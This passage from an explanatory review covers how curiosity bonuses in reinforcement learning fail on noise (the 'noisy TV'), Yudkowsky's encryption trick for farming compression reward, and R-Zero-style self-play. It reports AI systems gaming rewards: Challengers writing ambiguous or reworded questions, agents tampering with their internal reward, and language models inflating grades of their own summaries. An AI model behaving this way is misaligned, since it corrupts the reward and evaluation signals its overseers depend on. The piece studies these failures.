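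The team tested the method in MiniGrid, the grid of rooms where one action fills about half of the next observation with random values. Their agent explored almost as well with this noise as without it, while RND's exploration went from good to poor when the noise was added. In Mario and Space Invaders, where the agents had no task reward, the team added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph from a set of 50,000. With the photographs available, noise subtraction did better than RND, inverse-dynamics features, raw pixel error and a set of forward models. Without the photographs, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better. When the team replaced the photographs in Mario with uniformly random pixels, only noise subtraction avoided a collapse.

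They also varied η and λ. Arranged by the ratio η/λ, their results show when the protection works:

| Test | η/λ | Result without noise action | Result with noise action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, new states visited | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |
| | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| | 20 | 115 | 107 |
| Mario, greatest distance | 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 |
| | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| | 1 | 725 | 814 |
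| | 2 | 616 | 715 |
| | 20 | 598 | 641 |

In Mario, the noise reduced the distance only at the two settings where η/λ was below 1, as the formula predicts. In MiniGrid, the ratio had to be well above 1. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attributed this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which made the network slow to predict variance. Another likely reason is that they set negative bonuses to zero in MiniGrid. Even if the subtraction is right on average, presses with unusually large errors still give a positive bonus, and presses with small errors no longer give a negative one.

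The protection also had a drawback in Mario, where the setting that took the agent furthest without the noise action, at 1,092, was the one that the noise hurt most.

### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, avoid estimating the noise at all. They train five forward models, each starting from different random weights and learning from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of the five predictions:

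bonus = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, fᵢ is one model's prediction and f̄ is the average of all five predictions. The actual outcome doesn't appear in the formula.

In an unfamiliar corridor, the models' predictions differ because none of the models has trained there. At the random button, their predictions of how often each picture appears also differ at first, but with training they all approach the same best prediction, 0.1 for each picture. The predictions are still wrong at every press, but they no longer differ from one another, so the bonus fades.

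If each model records the frequencies in its own sample of n presses, the average bonus is about 0.72/n, or 0.07 after ten presses and 0.007 after a hundred. With 50,000 pictures instead of ten, the average would rise only to about 0.8/n, whereas a count-based bonus fades far more slowly with that many pictures.

The method should also work for outcomes that are not random but are too complicated to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm moving a bunch of keys. A prediction-error bonus could keep the arm playing with the keys indefinitely, because no practical model can predict the position of every key.

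The television test for disagreement used the Unity maze in which the agent has a remote control. The agent earned the task reward as well as the bonus. Disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the television, and disagreement did better with it. This agent could start anywhere in the maze, while in the original experiment by Burda and colleagues it started in the room furthest from the goal. An agent that sometimes starts near the goal can find the reward by luck, so this was probably an easier test for both methods.

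Mavor-Parker and colleagues got mixed results with the same idea. Several models coped with the noise in MiniGrid but not with the photographs in Mario and Space Invaders. In Mario, they did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. The team suggests that the method fails when the trap contains many new states.

The arithmetic above, which suggests that the number of pictures shouldn't matter much, assumes that the models give equal weight to all their past data. A neural network that keeps training at a fixed rate gives more weight to its latest examples. If each model moves a tenth of the way towards every picture it trains on, and the models train on different presses, their predictions never settle. The bonus then levels off permanently at about 0.04 per press, about a twenty-fourth of the prediction-error bonus. Many implementations also rescale the bonus by its recent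 size, which would magnify whatever is left once the rest of the maze is familiar.

Jarrett and colleagues point to the opposite problem. With large networks, the models often converge on the same output too early, which would remove the bonus where the agent still has something to learn.

### Making sense of the outcome afterwards

Curiosity in Hindsight, a method by Jarrett and colleagues, rewards the agent only for outcomes that don't make sense even in hindsight. They introduce it with the example of betting that a hidden die will show a 6. You can't predict whether you'll win, but if you lose, you can tell that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which fully explains the loss. You therefore have no reason to keep betting just to learn the rules.

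After each step, one network receives the situation x, the action a and the outcome x′, and produces a list of numbers, z. A second network, f, has to reconstruct the outcome from x, a and z. The bonus has two parts:

bonus = w‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log [p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

The weight w is 1 in their experiments. On average, the second part measures how much z reveals about the situation and the action. Without it, z could simply be a copy of the outcome. Every reconstruction would then be perfect, even in a room the agent had never entered, and the agent would have no reason to explore. But a copy of the outcome also reveals which room the agent is in, so the second part rules it out. (In practice, a third network estimates this part by learning to tell real combinations of x, a and z from mismatched ones.)

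In the random button example, suppose the device draws a number from 1 to 10 at every step but shows the matching picture only if the agent presses. The ideal z is that number. It is unrelated to whether the agent pressed, but combined with a press it determines the picture exactly. Both parts of the bonus are then zero. The agent still earns a bonus for pressing until the networks find such a z.

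Jarrett and colleagues prove that the bonus disappears entirely if the networks can represent the right answer and training finds it. In their experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the reconstruction error became very small but didn't reach zero.

The test most like a remote control was their small maze in which doing nothing covered the agent's view with random pixels. This noise trapped the prediction-error agent and hurt RND badly, but the hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise. When the pixels appeared by themselves, the hindsight agent took slightly longer to adapt but did just as well in the end.

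They also tested noise that was always present but that the agent could make stronger or weaker. In Montezuma's Revenge, they added a layer of random pixels to every frame. Each pixel drifted up or down by 1 after some actions and by 11 after others. The hindsight agent performed better than the prediction-error agent, which did very badly.

With sticky actions, the hindsight agent still found most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, about 25% fewer than without them, but its score fell by about 75%. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the lower score to the game itself being harder, since a repeated action can kill the character whatever bonus the agent uses.

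In another check, the researchers added a strip of random grey patches to the bottom of each frame and made the patches depend partly on the action. An ordinary forward model predicted the rest of the picture well but missed the strip. A network that received only the action and z recovered the strip but little else. This is good evidence that z captured the noise rather than copying the whole outcome.

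### Rewarding improvement

Hou and colleagues adapted Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy, rewarding improvement in the model, to large neural networks. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, compares the current forward model with the version before its last update:

bonus = g(o, a) − ln(current model's mean squared error)

A second network, g, predicts the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the model would have made after observation o and action a. The bonus is positive if the current model's error is lower than g predicts.

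At the random button, an untrained model that predicts 0 in every place has a squared error of 1, and the best possible model has an error of 0.9. If the model updates after every press, the agent can earn a total bonus of only about ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, for learning all it can about the button. In a corridor where each visit halves the error, one visit earns ln 2, or 0.69. In the long run, pressing the button earns nothing on average. The agent also earns no bonus until it has recorded enough errors to train g, about a hundred in most of the team's experiments.

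When the bonus is based on the logarithm of the error, halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one. An agent could therefore keep earning a bonus for improvements too small to matter, until the model's error stops falling.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the bonus is zero when the model has learned nothing and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. This guarantees a reward for learning, but it sets no upper limit on the bonus, so it doesn't rule out a large bonus for learning very little.

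How an agent measures improvement also matters. In a simpler scheme that Bhaskara and Wang describe, the agent measures the error on an outcome, trains on that same outcome, and measures the error again. They expect this reward to fade for random results, but it won't if the model always moves a tenth of the way towards the picture it has just seen. With ten random pictures, each update cuts the distance to that picture from about 0.95 to 0.85, so every press earns nearly 0.1 however long the agent has been pressing. Hou and colleagues avoid this by comparing errors on outcomes that the model hasn't yet trained on.

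The main exploration test used the three-room maze without noise, with the flickering wall, and with the photographs that appeared when the agent stayed idle. Averaged over ten runs, the learning-progress agent visited about 1,269 of the 2,176 possible states without noise, 1,434 with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the photographs. The best result without noise was 1,276, from EDT, which rewards observations many steps away from those in memory. All the rival methods visited fewer states when there was noise.

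The learning-progress agent did better with noise than without it. Noise shouldn't help exploration, so some of the differences in this test may be due to chance. Even so, nothing suggests that the photographs trapped the agent.

The team then tested three Atari games, each with and without idle actions that brought up photographs. The agents also earned the game's points. Learning progress gave the highest score in four of the six comparisons. With the photographs, its score was 3.9% lower in Space Invaders, 4.7% lower in Up'n Down and 0.3% higher in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, which rewards distance between states according to a learned measure, had the best score in Space Invaders without the photographs but lost its entire score when they were added.

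### Why did noise subtraction do so badly in 2025?

Hou and colleagues' broadest comparison used MountainCar, a simple simulation in which the agent drives a car in a valley. They gave the agent an extra control. Whenever it set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent received a random observation. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 regions, counted how many each agent visited, and averaged the counts over five runs.

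| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but it also started well below disagreement. With noise, the two differed by only six percentage points, and the learning-progress runs varied by about 15 points either way. So this test doesn't clearly show that learning progress is the better choice with noise.

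Some of the fall would also have happened without an attraction to noise. An untrained agent that sets the extra control above zero half the time freezes the car for half of its steps. All the agents faced this handicap, so it can't explain the large differences between them.

Noise subtraction's result is the most surprising, because the method did so well in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own tests. But it covered only a third of the regions even without noise, so being trapped by randomness can't fully explain its poor result.

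The settings are one possible cause. Mavor-Parker and colleagues chose theirs by trying several and adding up the results with and without noise. In their MiniGrid tests, changing λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the number of new states visited with noise from 92 to 5. Hou and colleagues don't list their values of η and λ for MountainCar. A λ that was too high would have kept rewarding the agent for the noise, and one that was too low would have made the method subtract too much everywhere and discourage exploration even without noise.

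The method can also treat errors from inexperience as noise. The network learns its variances from its own errors, and early in training many of those errors come from too little training. If it learns to predict large errors before it learns to predict the outcome, the bonus disappears from places that are still worth exploring. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not separate the two kinds of error cleanly, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar observations. This could explain the low coverage when there was no noise, but the coverage figures alone can't show whether it did.

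Each team's own method did best, or close to it, in that team's own noisy environments, so neither set of tests shows that one method is simply better. A fairer comparison would tune every method with equal effort, then test them in environments that none of them had been tuned on.

### Before the agent can recognise the noise

None of these methods can detect from a single press that a result is random. A new picture might be the start of a pattern that the model will soon learn, so the agent has to collect some examples to find out, and it may earn a bonus while it does.

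Hou and colleagues measured this delay with the handwritten-digit task, in which a 0 stays the same and a 1 turns into a random digit. Their learning-progress bonus fell to about zero for both digits after roughly 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps, and until then it gave the random and predictable digits different bonuses, so an agent could have come to prefer the random ones. EDT kept giving the random digits a larger bonus.

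A temporary bonus can attract an agent almost as strongly as a permanent one. In the earlier example, a bonus that lasts for 400 presses is worth about 88 units at the start, compared with 90 for one that lasts forever. But the temporary bonus eventually runs out, and each press gives the model another example of the noise, which should lead the agent to stop pressing.

A few hundred wasted presses make little difference to an agent with millions of steps and only one button. They matter much more for a robot with a limited battery, or in a building where every room has a different device and the model has to learn about each one separately.

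Making a method dismiss noise faster doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a hard but learnable pattern can look random at first, and an agent that gives up too soon will never learn it.

### Work from 2026

Several papers from 2026 address the problem, but in two of their experiments the noise depends on the agent's location rather than on a particular action. Bhaskara and Wang train a separate critic network to predict how much error will remain once the forward model has finished learning. The bonus is the current error minus this prediction. In their grid, where half the cells show random pixels, this produced a more accurate forward model than raw prediction error, RND or visit counts did. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) tests another bonus in a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region, and the agent still covered the whole grid. Neither experiment shows what would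 happen if the agent could produce the noise anywhere.

In June 2026, Elmoznino and colleagues called it an open problem to learn a summary of observations that makes surprise-based exploration robust to irreducible noise.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, consider a device that the agent controls, but they analyse it mathematically instead of training agents. Their example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then switches the display off. The display responds to button presses with digits and colours, partly at random. The agent already knows the odds, so playing with the display teaches it nothing.

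An agent that maximises surprise never inspects the machine, whatever its discount factor. An agent with a count-based bonus makes the same choice if it adds up its reward over at least 64 steps. These are the optimal policies for each bonus, so better training would only make the agent choose the display more reliably.

Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs works better, because the display doesn't change those beliefs. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, and the agent considers all of them possible, a policy that explores strictly better always gains more information in total. This holds only if later gains count as much as earlier ones. They also show that rewarding individual changes in belief can favour a policy that learns less, but in several stages, over one that learns everything at once.

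## Can an agent manufacture novelty that can be learned?

Even if a curiosity bonus gives no reward for pure noise, an agent could still get reward from a device whose output looks like noise at first and later turns out to be perfectly regular. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described such a device at a 2009 conference, in response to a talk by Schmidhuber.

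### Rewarding compression

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extends his 1991 remedy from the agent's latest predictions to everything it has ever observed. The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces it. If C is the length of the program in bits, then

bonus = C(old program, history) − C(new program, history)

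Both programs have to describe the same history, so the agent gets no reward just for collecting more data. It also gets none in a dark room, which it can already describe in a few bits, or in front of white noise, which has no shorter description. Discovering Newton's law of gravity would bring it a large reward, because one short formula shortens the record of every falling apple.

In the paper, Schmidhuber adds this bonus to a task reward. According to Yudkowsky's later account, Schmidhuber went further in the talk and presented compression progress as the only goal an AI would need, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would get more reward by building something that encrypts regular streams of 1s and 0s with a secret key and then reveals the key.

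### A million zeros and a key

Suppose the device starts with a million zeros. It draws a random key of 256 bits, encrypts the zeros with a standard cipher, and shows the agent the result. Without the key, the agent can't find a pattern and has to store all million bits. Then the device shows the agent the key. The agent can now replace the million bits with the key and a program that runs the cipher, which together might take 10,000 bits.

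| What the agent has seen | Shortest description it can find (bits) | Bonus (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First encrypted stream | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| First key | 10,256 | 990,000 |
| Second encrypted stream | 1,010,256 | 0 |
| Second key | 10,512 | 1,000,000 |

The first bonus is 990,000 because the old program would have needed 1,000,256 bits for the stream and the key together. The second is slightly larger because the agent already has the cipher program. After that, the bonus doesn't shrink as long as each device draws a new key.

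A million unencrypted zeros would have earned the agent almost no reward, because it could have compressed them as soon as they arrived. Encrypted zeros take up a lot of storage until the agent can use the key to compress them.

The device's total bonus on the first stream is within about 1% of the most that any data could produce. An agent's lifetime bonuses equal the total number of bits it used to encode its observations as they arrived, minus the length of its final description of them. An agent that can always store raw data never needs much more than one bit to encode each bit it observes, so its total bonus can't be much larger than the amount of data it has seen. By comparison, discovering a new law of physics that shortened a million-bit record of falling objects by a tenth would earn the agent only 100,000 bits.

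### When does the trick work?

The agent must not know the key beforehand. Schmidhuber's agent stores its own actions, so if it typed in the key itself, it could compress the stream immediately. The device can instead generate the key from physical randomness, as Yudkowsky proposed and as ordinary computers already do.

The agent must also be unable to break the cipher. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a machine that tested a trillion trillion of them per second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all. If no attack is faster than trying every key, this condition holds for any agent anyone could build.

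It may not hold in theory, though, as Looks (2010) points out in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. This short paper, in which Looks thanks Schmidhuber for discussion, is the closest thing to a published reply. It discusses Steve Rayhawk's version of the objection, in which the agent learns the hidden starting number, or seed, of a pseudorandom generator.

The answer depends on whether the agent penalizes programs for their running time. If it doesn't, then before the key appears, the agent could describe the stream with a program that tries every key until the start of the stream decrypts to zeros, and then writes out the rest. This program needs only the first few hundred bits of the stream, so it is about as short as one that contains the key, and seeing the key brings no reward.

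Schmidhuber's paper also gives a second measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time, so that halving the time is worth as much as saving one bit. Trying all the keys takes about 2²⁵⁶ runs of the cipher. Writing out the stream takes about 2¹³, if the cipher works in blocks of 128 bits. The key therefore saves about 243 bits, a tiny fraction of a million. (Looks arrives at an even smaller gain, logarithmic in the length of the seed. The saving shrinks like this if the stream is so long that writing it out takes nearly as long as the search.)

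Neither calculation helps a real agent, because it could never run the search to find out that the short program works. Schmidhuber meant the principle for agents with limited computing power, so Looks concedes this point.

The last condition is that the agent gets no credit for the trick in advance, even though it may know exactly how the device works and fully expect the stream to shrink when the key appears. Schmidhuber's formula leaves out this expectation and compares only the programs the agent actually has. A designer could subtract the progress the agent expected, but then the agent would also get no reward for learning what it expected to learn from a textbook. That would defeat the purpose of the bonus, because Schmidhuber's agent is supposed to choose its actions by how much progress it expects from them.

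All three conditions therefore seem easy to meet, at least for an agent that can build the device and use the key. Nobody appears to have tested this with a trained agent, and the forward models used in experiments so far could hardly learn to run a cipher.

### Should the designer rule it out?

Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and more for data such as books and faces. This would remove the reward for generating pseudorandom sequences, but the designer would have to decide in advance what is worth learning. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), which appeared in a volume that Schmidhuber and Looks co-edited, makes a similar but broader argument that simple designs are not enough and favours learning human values in detail.

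Another option is to reward better predictions of new data instead of shorter descriptions of old data. Schmidhuber's paper assumes that in realistic worlds, explaining the past better can only help to predict the future. This assumption fails for the device, because knowing one key doesn't help to predict the next. Learning Progress Monitoring, which tests the forward model on outcomes it hasn't yet trained on, would give no bonus for a key that explains only old data.

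But a simpler device might get around that. It could draw a random picture, show it for the next hundred presses, and then draw another. A neural network that learns slowly would improve over those hundred presses and have something new to learn after each change. The agent's net bonus would depend on how the method treats the jump in error when the picture changes. The jump could cancel the gains if the method counts it as negative progress, but the gains remain if the method compares the old and new models on the same picture, as Schmidhuber's formula would.

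Such behaviour may not always be a failure. Schmidhuber describes artists as people who earn this kind of reward by creating new regularities, and the formula has no term that distinguishes a painting from a picture machine. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) calls an observation interesting if it makes the stored history easier to describe, or if the history makes the observation easier to describe. The secret key fits this definition very well, even though it is just 256 random bits.

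### Language models that write their own problems

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also connect curiosity to language models that train on data they generate. Curious agents and these models both need a way to identify what they can still learn, as opposed to what is random or already known. Prediction error is one such criterion, and the paper lists the noisy TV as a case where it fails.

In a 1997 system by Schmidhuber, two programs set each other problems. Each program could propose an experiment and bet on the result, and the other could accept the bet by predicting a different result. The system ran the experiment and transferred the stake from the loser to the winner. A program could not win just by proposing something random, because it had to predict the result better than its opponent.

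Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of one language model in a similar loop, but without an experiment to settle who is right. The Challenger writes questions, mostly in mathematics, and the Solver answers each one several times. If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the Challenger's basic reward, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) writes it, is

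reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is 1 if half the answers agree, 0.2 if 90% agree, and 0 if they all do. The Solver then trains on the questions with intermediate agreement, treating its most common answer to each as correct.

The reward is meant to favor questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, but it measures only disagreement among the Solver's answers, which a badly written question can also cause. Suppose the Challenger asks for the third side of a triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The question doesn't specify a right angle, so any length between 1 and 7 is possible. If the Solver answers 5 half the time and gives other answers the rest of the time, the Challenger gets the maximum reward and the Solver learns to treat 5 as correct.

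### Harder questions or worse ones?

The Solver's answers became less reliable during training. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of the majority-vote labels, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. Over the same three rounds, a four-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 before training to 49.1, according to *R-Zero*'s project page, so the wrong labels had not yet outweighed the benefits of training.

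Falling accuracy doesn't by itself show that the Challenger had learned to write ambiguous questions, because majority votes also fail on hard questions that have a correct answer. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) tested a similar model on 29,434 problems with known answers. The majority was right 87% of the time where at least half of the model's attempts agreed, but 69% of the time on problems the model was unsure about, which are the kind R-Zero's Challenger is rewarded for finding.

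In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions from each of five rounds and used a stronger language model to judge which were valid, meaning free of problems such as missing conditions, ambiguous definitions and contradictions. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Two members of the team had also worked on R-Zero.

R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions with 30% to 80% agreement, made this worse. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid. For the valid share to fall that far, an invalid question must have been about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. This is the strongest evidence that moderate disagreement selects for bad questions. It doesn't prove that the reward caused the decline over the five rounds, because a small model may also make more mistakes when it tries to write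 harder questions. Rewarding the Challenger for difficulty in some other way would help separate these explanations.

To test whether the invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained the model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version included 507 invalid questions, which a stronger model had repaired in the other. Training with the invalid questions barely raised the model's average score on seven mathematics tests, from 46.2 to 46.5, while training with the repaired ones raised it to 49.9.

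The Challenger also got around R-Zero's penalty for repetition, which applies to questions that share much of their wording with others in the same batch. By the fifth round, three types of problem, repeated with different wording, symbols or numbers, made up 59.5% of the sampled training questions. The penalty had split the most common type into 22 groups, as if they were different problems. This resembles a television with many channels, because the questions score as new on a measure of surface similarity while the underlying task stays the same.

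When Li and colleagues continued R-Zero for ten rounds, its average score peaked in the third and ended 11.6 points below the untrained model. Their own method first uses a stronger model's judgements to teach the Solver to recognise invalid questions. The Challenger then loses reward if the Solver calls a question invalid in most of its attempts. It also earns nothing for a valid question that repeats the task of any of eight others drawn from the batch. After ten rounds, this method was 5.8 points above the untrained model. It needed the stronger model's judgements at the start, so the improvement doesn't show that the loop can correct itself without outside help.

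### How close is this to a noisy TV?

The parallel between an ambiguous question and a random channel is an inference from how the two rewards work. In both cases, a system earns reward for uncertainty and can choose actions that cause it, even when there is nothing to learn. The Challenger is in one way more like the agent with the encryption device, because it creates its source of uncertainty instead of finding one in its environment.

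Unlike a random channel, however, the triangle question can become predictable, because the Solver can learn to answer 5 every time. The question then stops earning the Challenger a reward, even though it still has no correct answer, so the Challenger has to keep finding new questions that split the Solver's answers. But the damage spreads further than with a random channel, because the Solver learns false answers that it may also give elsewhere.

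### Running the program to get the answer

In *Absolute Zero*, a language model proposes and solves tasks about computer programs, such as working out what a program will output for a given input. The system finds the correct answer by running the program instead of taking a majority vote among the solver's answers, so the solver's mistakes can't make a wrong answer count as correct.

Running a program can check a solver's prediction only if the output stays the same from run to run. If a program flipped a simulated coin, a solver could correctly predict "heads" for one run and still be marked wrong because the next run came up tails. *Absolute Zero* (2025) therefore accepts only deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The rule is meant to keep answers easy to check, but it also removes the simplest kind of noisy TV.

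Requiring programs to be deterministic doesn't remove the kind of novelty that Yudkowsky described. A deterministic program can scramble its input by a long arithmetic rule and output only the last bit of the result. A solver that couldn't follow the rule would still guess right half the time. *Absolute Zero* rewards its proposer for tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time, so such a program would look like a task of useful difficulty for as long as the solver kept guessing.

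Even so, getting the answer by running something is much better than voting. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) applies the idea to questions about videos and compares the two kinds of label. Majority votes among eight attempts would have given the wrong answer to 57% of the questions with the smaller model and 48% with the larger one. Accepting only unanimous votes would not have solved the problem, because all eight of the smaller model's attempts agreed on a wrong answer for 21% of the questions.

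Programs can't settle every question, and systems that write questions for web search have had related problems. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives the question writer no difficulty reward if every attempt to answer fails. This removes the incentive to write impossible questions, but the triangle question would still earn a reward, and the paper acknowledges that some wrong and ambiguous answers remain. *Dr. Free* (2026) found a different failure in a system of this kind. The question writer had done no search for more than 80% of the questions labelled as needing several steps, and the answer to most questions was already in its starting passage. *Dr. Free* stops rewarding difficulty and bases the reward on information gain.

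*CompassPlay* (2026) makes a similar change for programming problems and mathematical proofs, on the grounds that a success rate can't show whether a problem is worth training on. It calculates how training on a new problem would change the solver, and rewards the question writer if that change points in the same direction as the change from training on a set of reference problems. A scrambled bit should earn little under this rule, since learning to guess it wouldn't help with anything else. For programming, the reference set is a fixed collection of outside problems with known solutions, so someone still has to choose what the system should get better at, as with Looks's weights.

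## Is channel-switching a form of wireheading?

Channel-switching is not wireheading in the strict sense, because the agent doesn't tamper with the machinery that computes its reward. It resembles wireheading in other ways, though, and some noisy-TV experiments come close to strict wireheading.

The word "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats could switch on the current by pressing a button and were soon addicted, "even forgetting to eat and sleep" (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). In AI, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the word for a learning agent's incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor".

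### Three ways to collect reward without doing the job

An agent's reward usually comes from a program that receives some information about the world and returns a number. Everitt and colleagues separate three ways in which an agent can get high numbers without doing what the designer wanted:

1. **Rewriting the reward.** The agent changes the program or its output. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
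2. **False inputs.** The agent leaves the program alone but feeds it misleading information. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.
3. **Gaming.** The program and its information are both in order, but the reward measures the wrong thing. The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon to hit the same three targets was gaming its reward.

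"Wireheading" always covers rewriting the reward, and many researchers also use it for false inputs. Gaming usually falls outside it.

The boundary between false inputs and gaming depends on what the designer expected. Even turning its head changes what an agent's reward program receives, but any designer would allow for that. Everitt and colleagues therefore count inputs as false only when the agent changes the relationship between the world and the program's information beyond the range the designer intended.

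### The television, the gun and the camera

The agent in the maze with a television was gaming its bonus rather than wireheading. The screen really showed a new picture, the picture appeared in the agent's view, and the program correctly calculated the prediction error. The same is true of the agent that kept firing until it ran out of ammunition, since the shots really happened.

An agent that covers its camera is feeding its reward program false inputs. Everitt and colleagues describe a simulated agent that earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens, and they then move with it. A curious agent would gain little from a plain cover, because darkness is easy to predict, so it would need a cover that kept changing.

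In several noisy-TV experiments, the images were not objects that the agent could walk up to or leave behind. Jarrett and colleagues' random pixels and Hou and colleagues' photographs covered the agent's view, and Savinov and colleagues' television filled a corner of it wherever the agent went, much like the diamonds on the lens.

Africa and Ting (2025) offer a formal test for wireheading in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They call an action "task-focused" if it affects the agent's observations only by changing the state of the world. A wireheading action changes the observations directly. If a television stands in the room, changing the channel is task-focused because the picture is part of the state of the world. An action that simply makes random pixels appear in the agent's view is wireheading.

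But an agent could receive the same images in both cases, and a prediction-error bonus would then be the same too. Someone who saw only the agent's observations and actions couldn't tell the two cases apart. The difference may not matter to a designer who wants to know whether the agent will get stuck. It matters more for choosing a remedy, since fixing the camera would stop only one of the two problems.

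A curious agent could also rewrite its reward in the strict sense. Its bonus depends on what its forward model has not yet learned, so if the agent could reset that model to its untrained state, every familiar corridor would be surprising again.

### The case for the comparison

Like the rats, the agent at the television can produce its own reward at any time. The reward also stops serving its purpose, because it now discourages exploration.

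Greater skill does not solve the problem, because if the bonus has enough weight, a better planner would only press the button more reliably. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with demonstrations of idealised agents, makes the same point about wireheading, calling it "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) explicitly compares channel-switching to wireheading. Metoyer trained agents with an extra action that tampered with their internal reward, and notes that the television is also a source of internal reward that the agent controls and that does not help with the task.

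The agents in those experiments had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's total discomfort, D, was the sum of the squares of the three numbers, and at each step it earned

bonus = D before − D after

The tampering action set all three needs to zero, although the agent had done nothing to satisfy them. In a task where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, 71 of 80 agents learned to succeed when this action was unavailable, but only 2 of 80 did when it was available.

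The bonus helped when agents could not tamper with it. In one setting, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the task reward alone, and all 20 learned it when they also received the bonus. When they could tamper with the bonus, only one learned the task.

However, Metoyer's bonuses mostly cancel out over an episode, because each step's "after" discomfort is the next step's "before" discomfort. This leaves only the starting discomfort minus the final discomfort, which can't exceed 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, whereas the bonus from the random button has no such cap.

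Because of the cap, it was never worth abandoning the task to tamper. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, the agent could earn more than 0.75 by solving the task, and the best plan found was to tamper once or twice and still reach the goal. The agents failed because they learned badly. Their choices stayed close to random, and they tampered on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for random choice. A penalty of 0.1 for each use was enough for all 20 agents in one setting to learn the task.

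In terms of skill, the television is closer to classic wireheading than this tampering is. A perfect learner would have solved Metoyer's task, but it would still stay at the television if the bonus had enough weight.

Metoyer also distinguishes wireheading from "farming", in which an agent exploits a cycle in the world, for example by dropping a key and picking it up again for another bonus. By that definition, changing the channel on a television in the room is farming, although Metoyer likens it to the tampering action. Savinov and Lillicrap describe the behavior in milder terms, as "self-surprise" and procrastination, which suggest an agent neglecting its work more than corrupting its reward.

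### The case against it

These similarities don't distinguish wireheading from gaming. The boat also found a way to keep collecting reward, its points also stopped serving their purpose, and a more skilful boat would have circled the lagoon more efficiently. The similarities show that channel-switching is a serious failure of the reward, but not that the agent has tampered with anything.

Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, their broader term for exploiting a flawed reward. They argue that preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent can't control the reward signal, whereas other reward hacking requires a better definition of what to reward. The television problem can be reduced by changing what is rewarded. Mavor-Parker and colleagues reduced the attraction of noise by subtracting expected randomness from the bonus, without putting anything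 out of the agent's reach.

In their own experiment, Africa and Ting trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers, and in one condition the grade was the reward. In that condition, one model's grades for its summaries of news articles rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, quality was about 0.20. A better definition of a good summary would not have helped, because the model could still have given itself a high grade.

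The reward accounts for only part of the inflation. Models overrated their own summaries by about 0.92 when the grade affected their reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so about 60% of the inflation occurred without any incentive.

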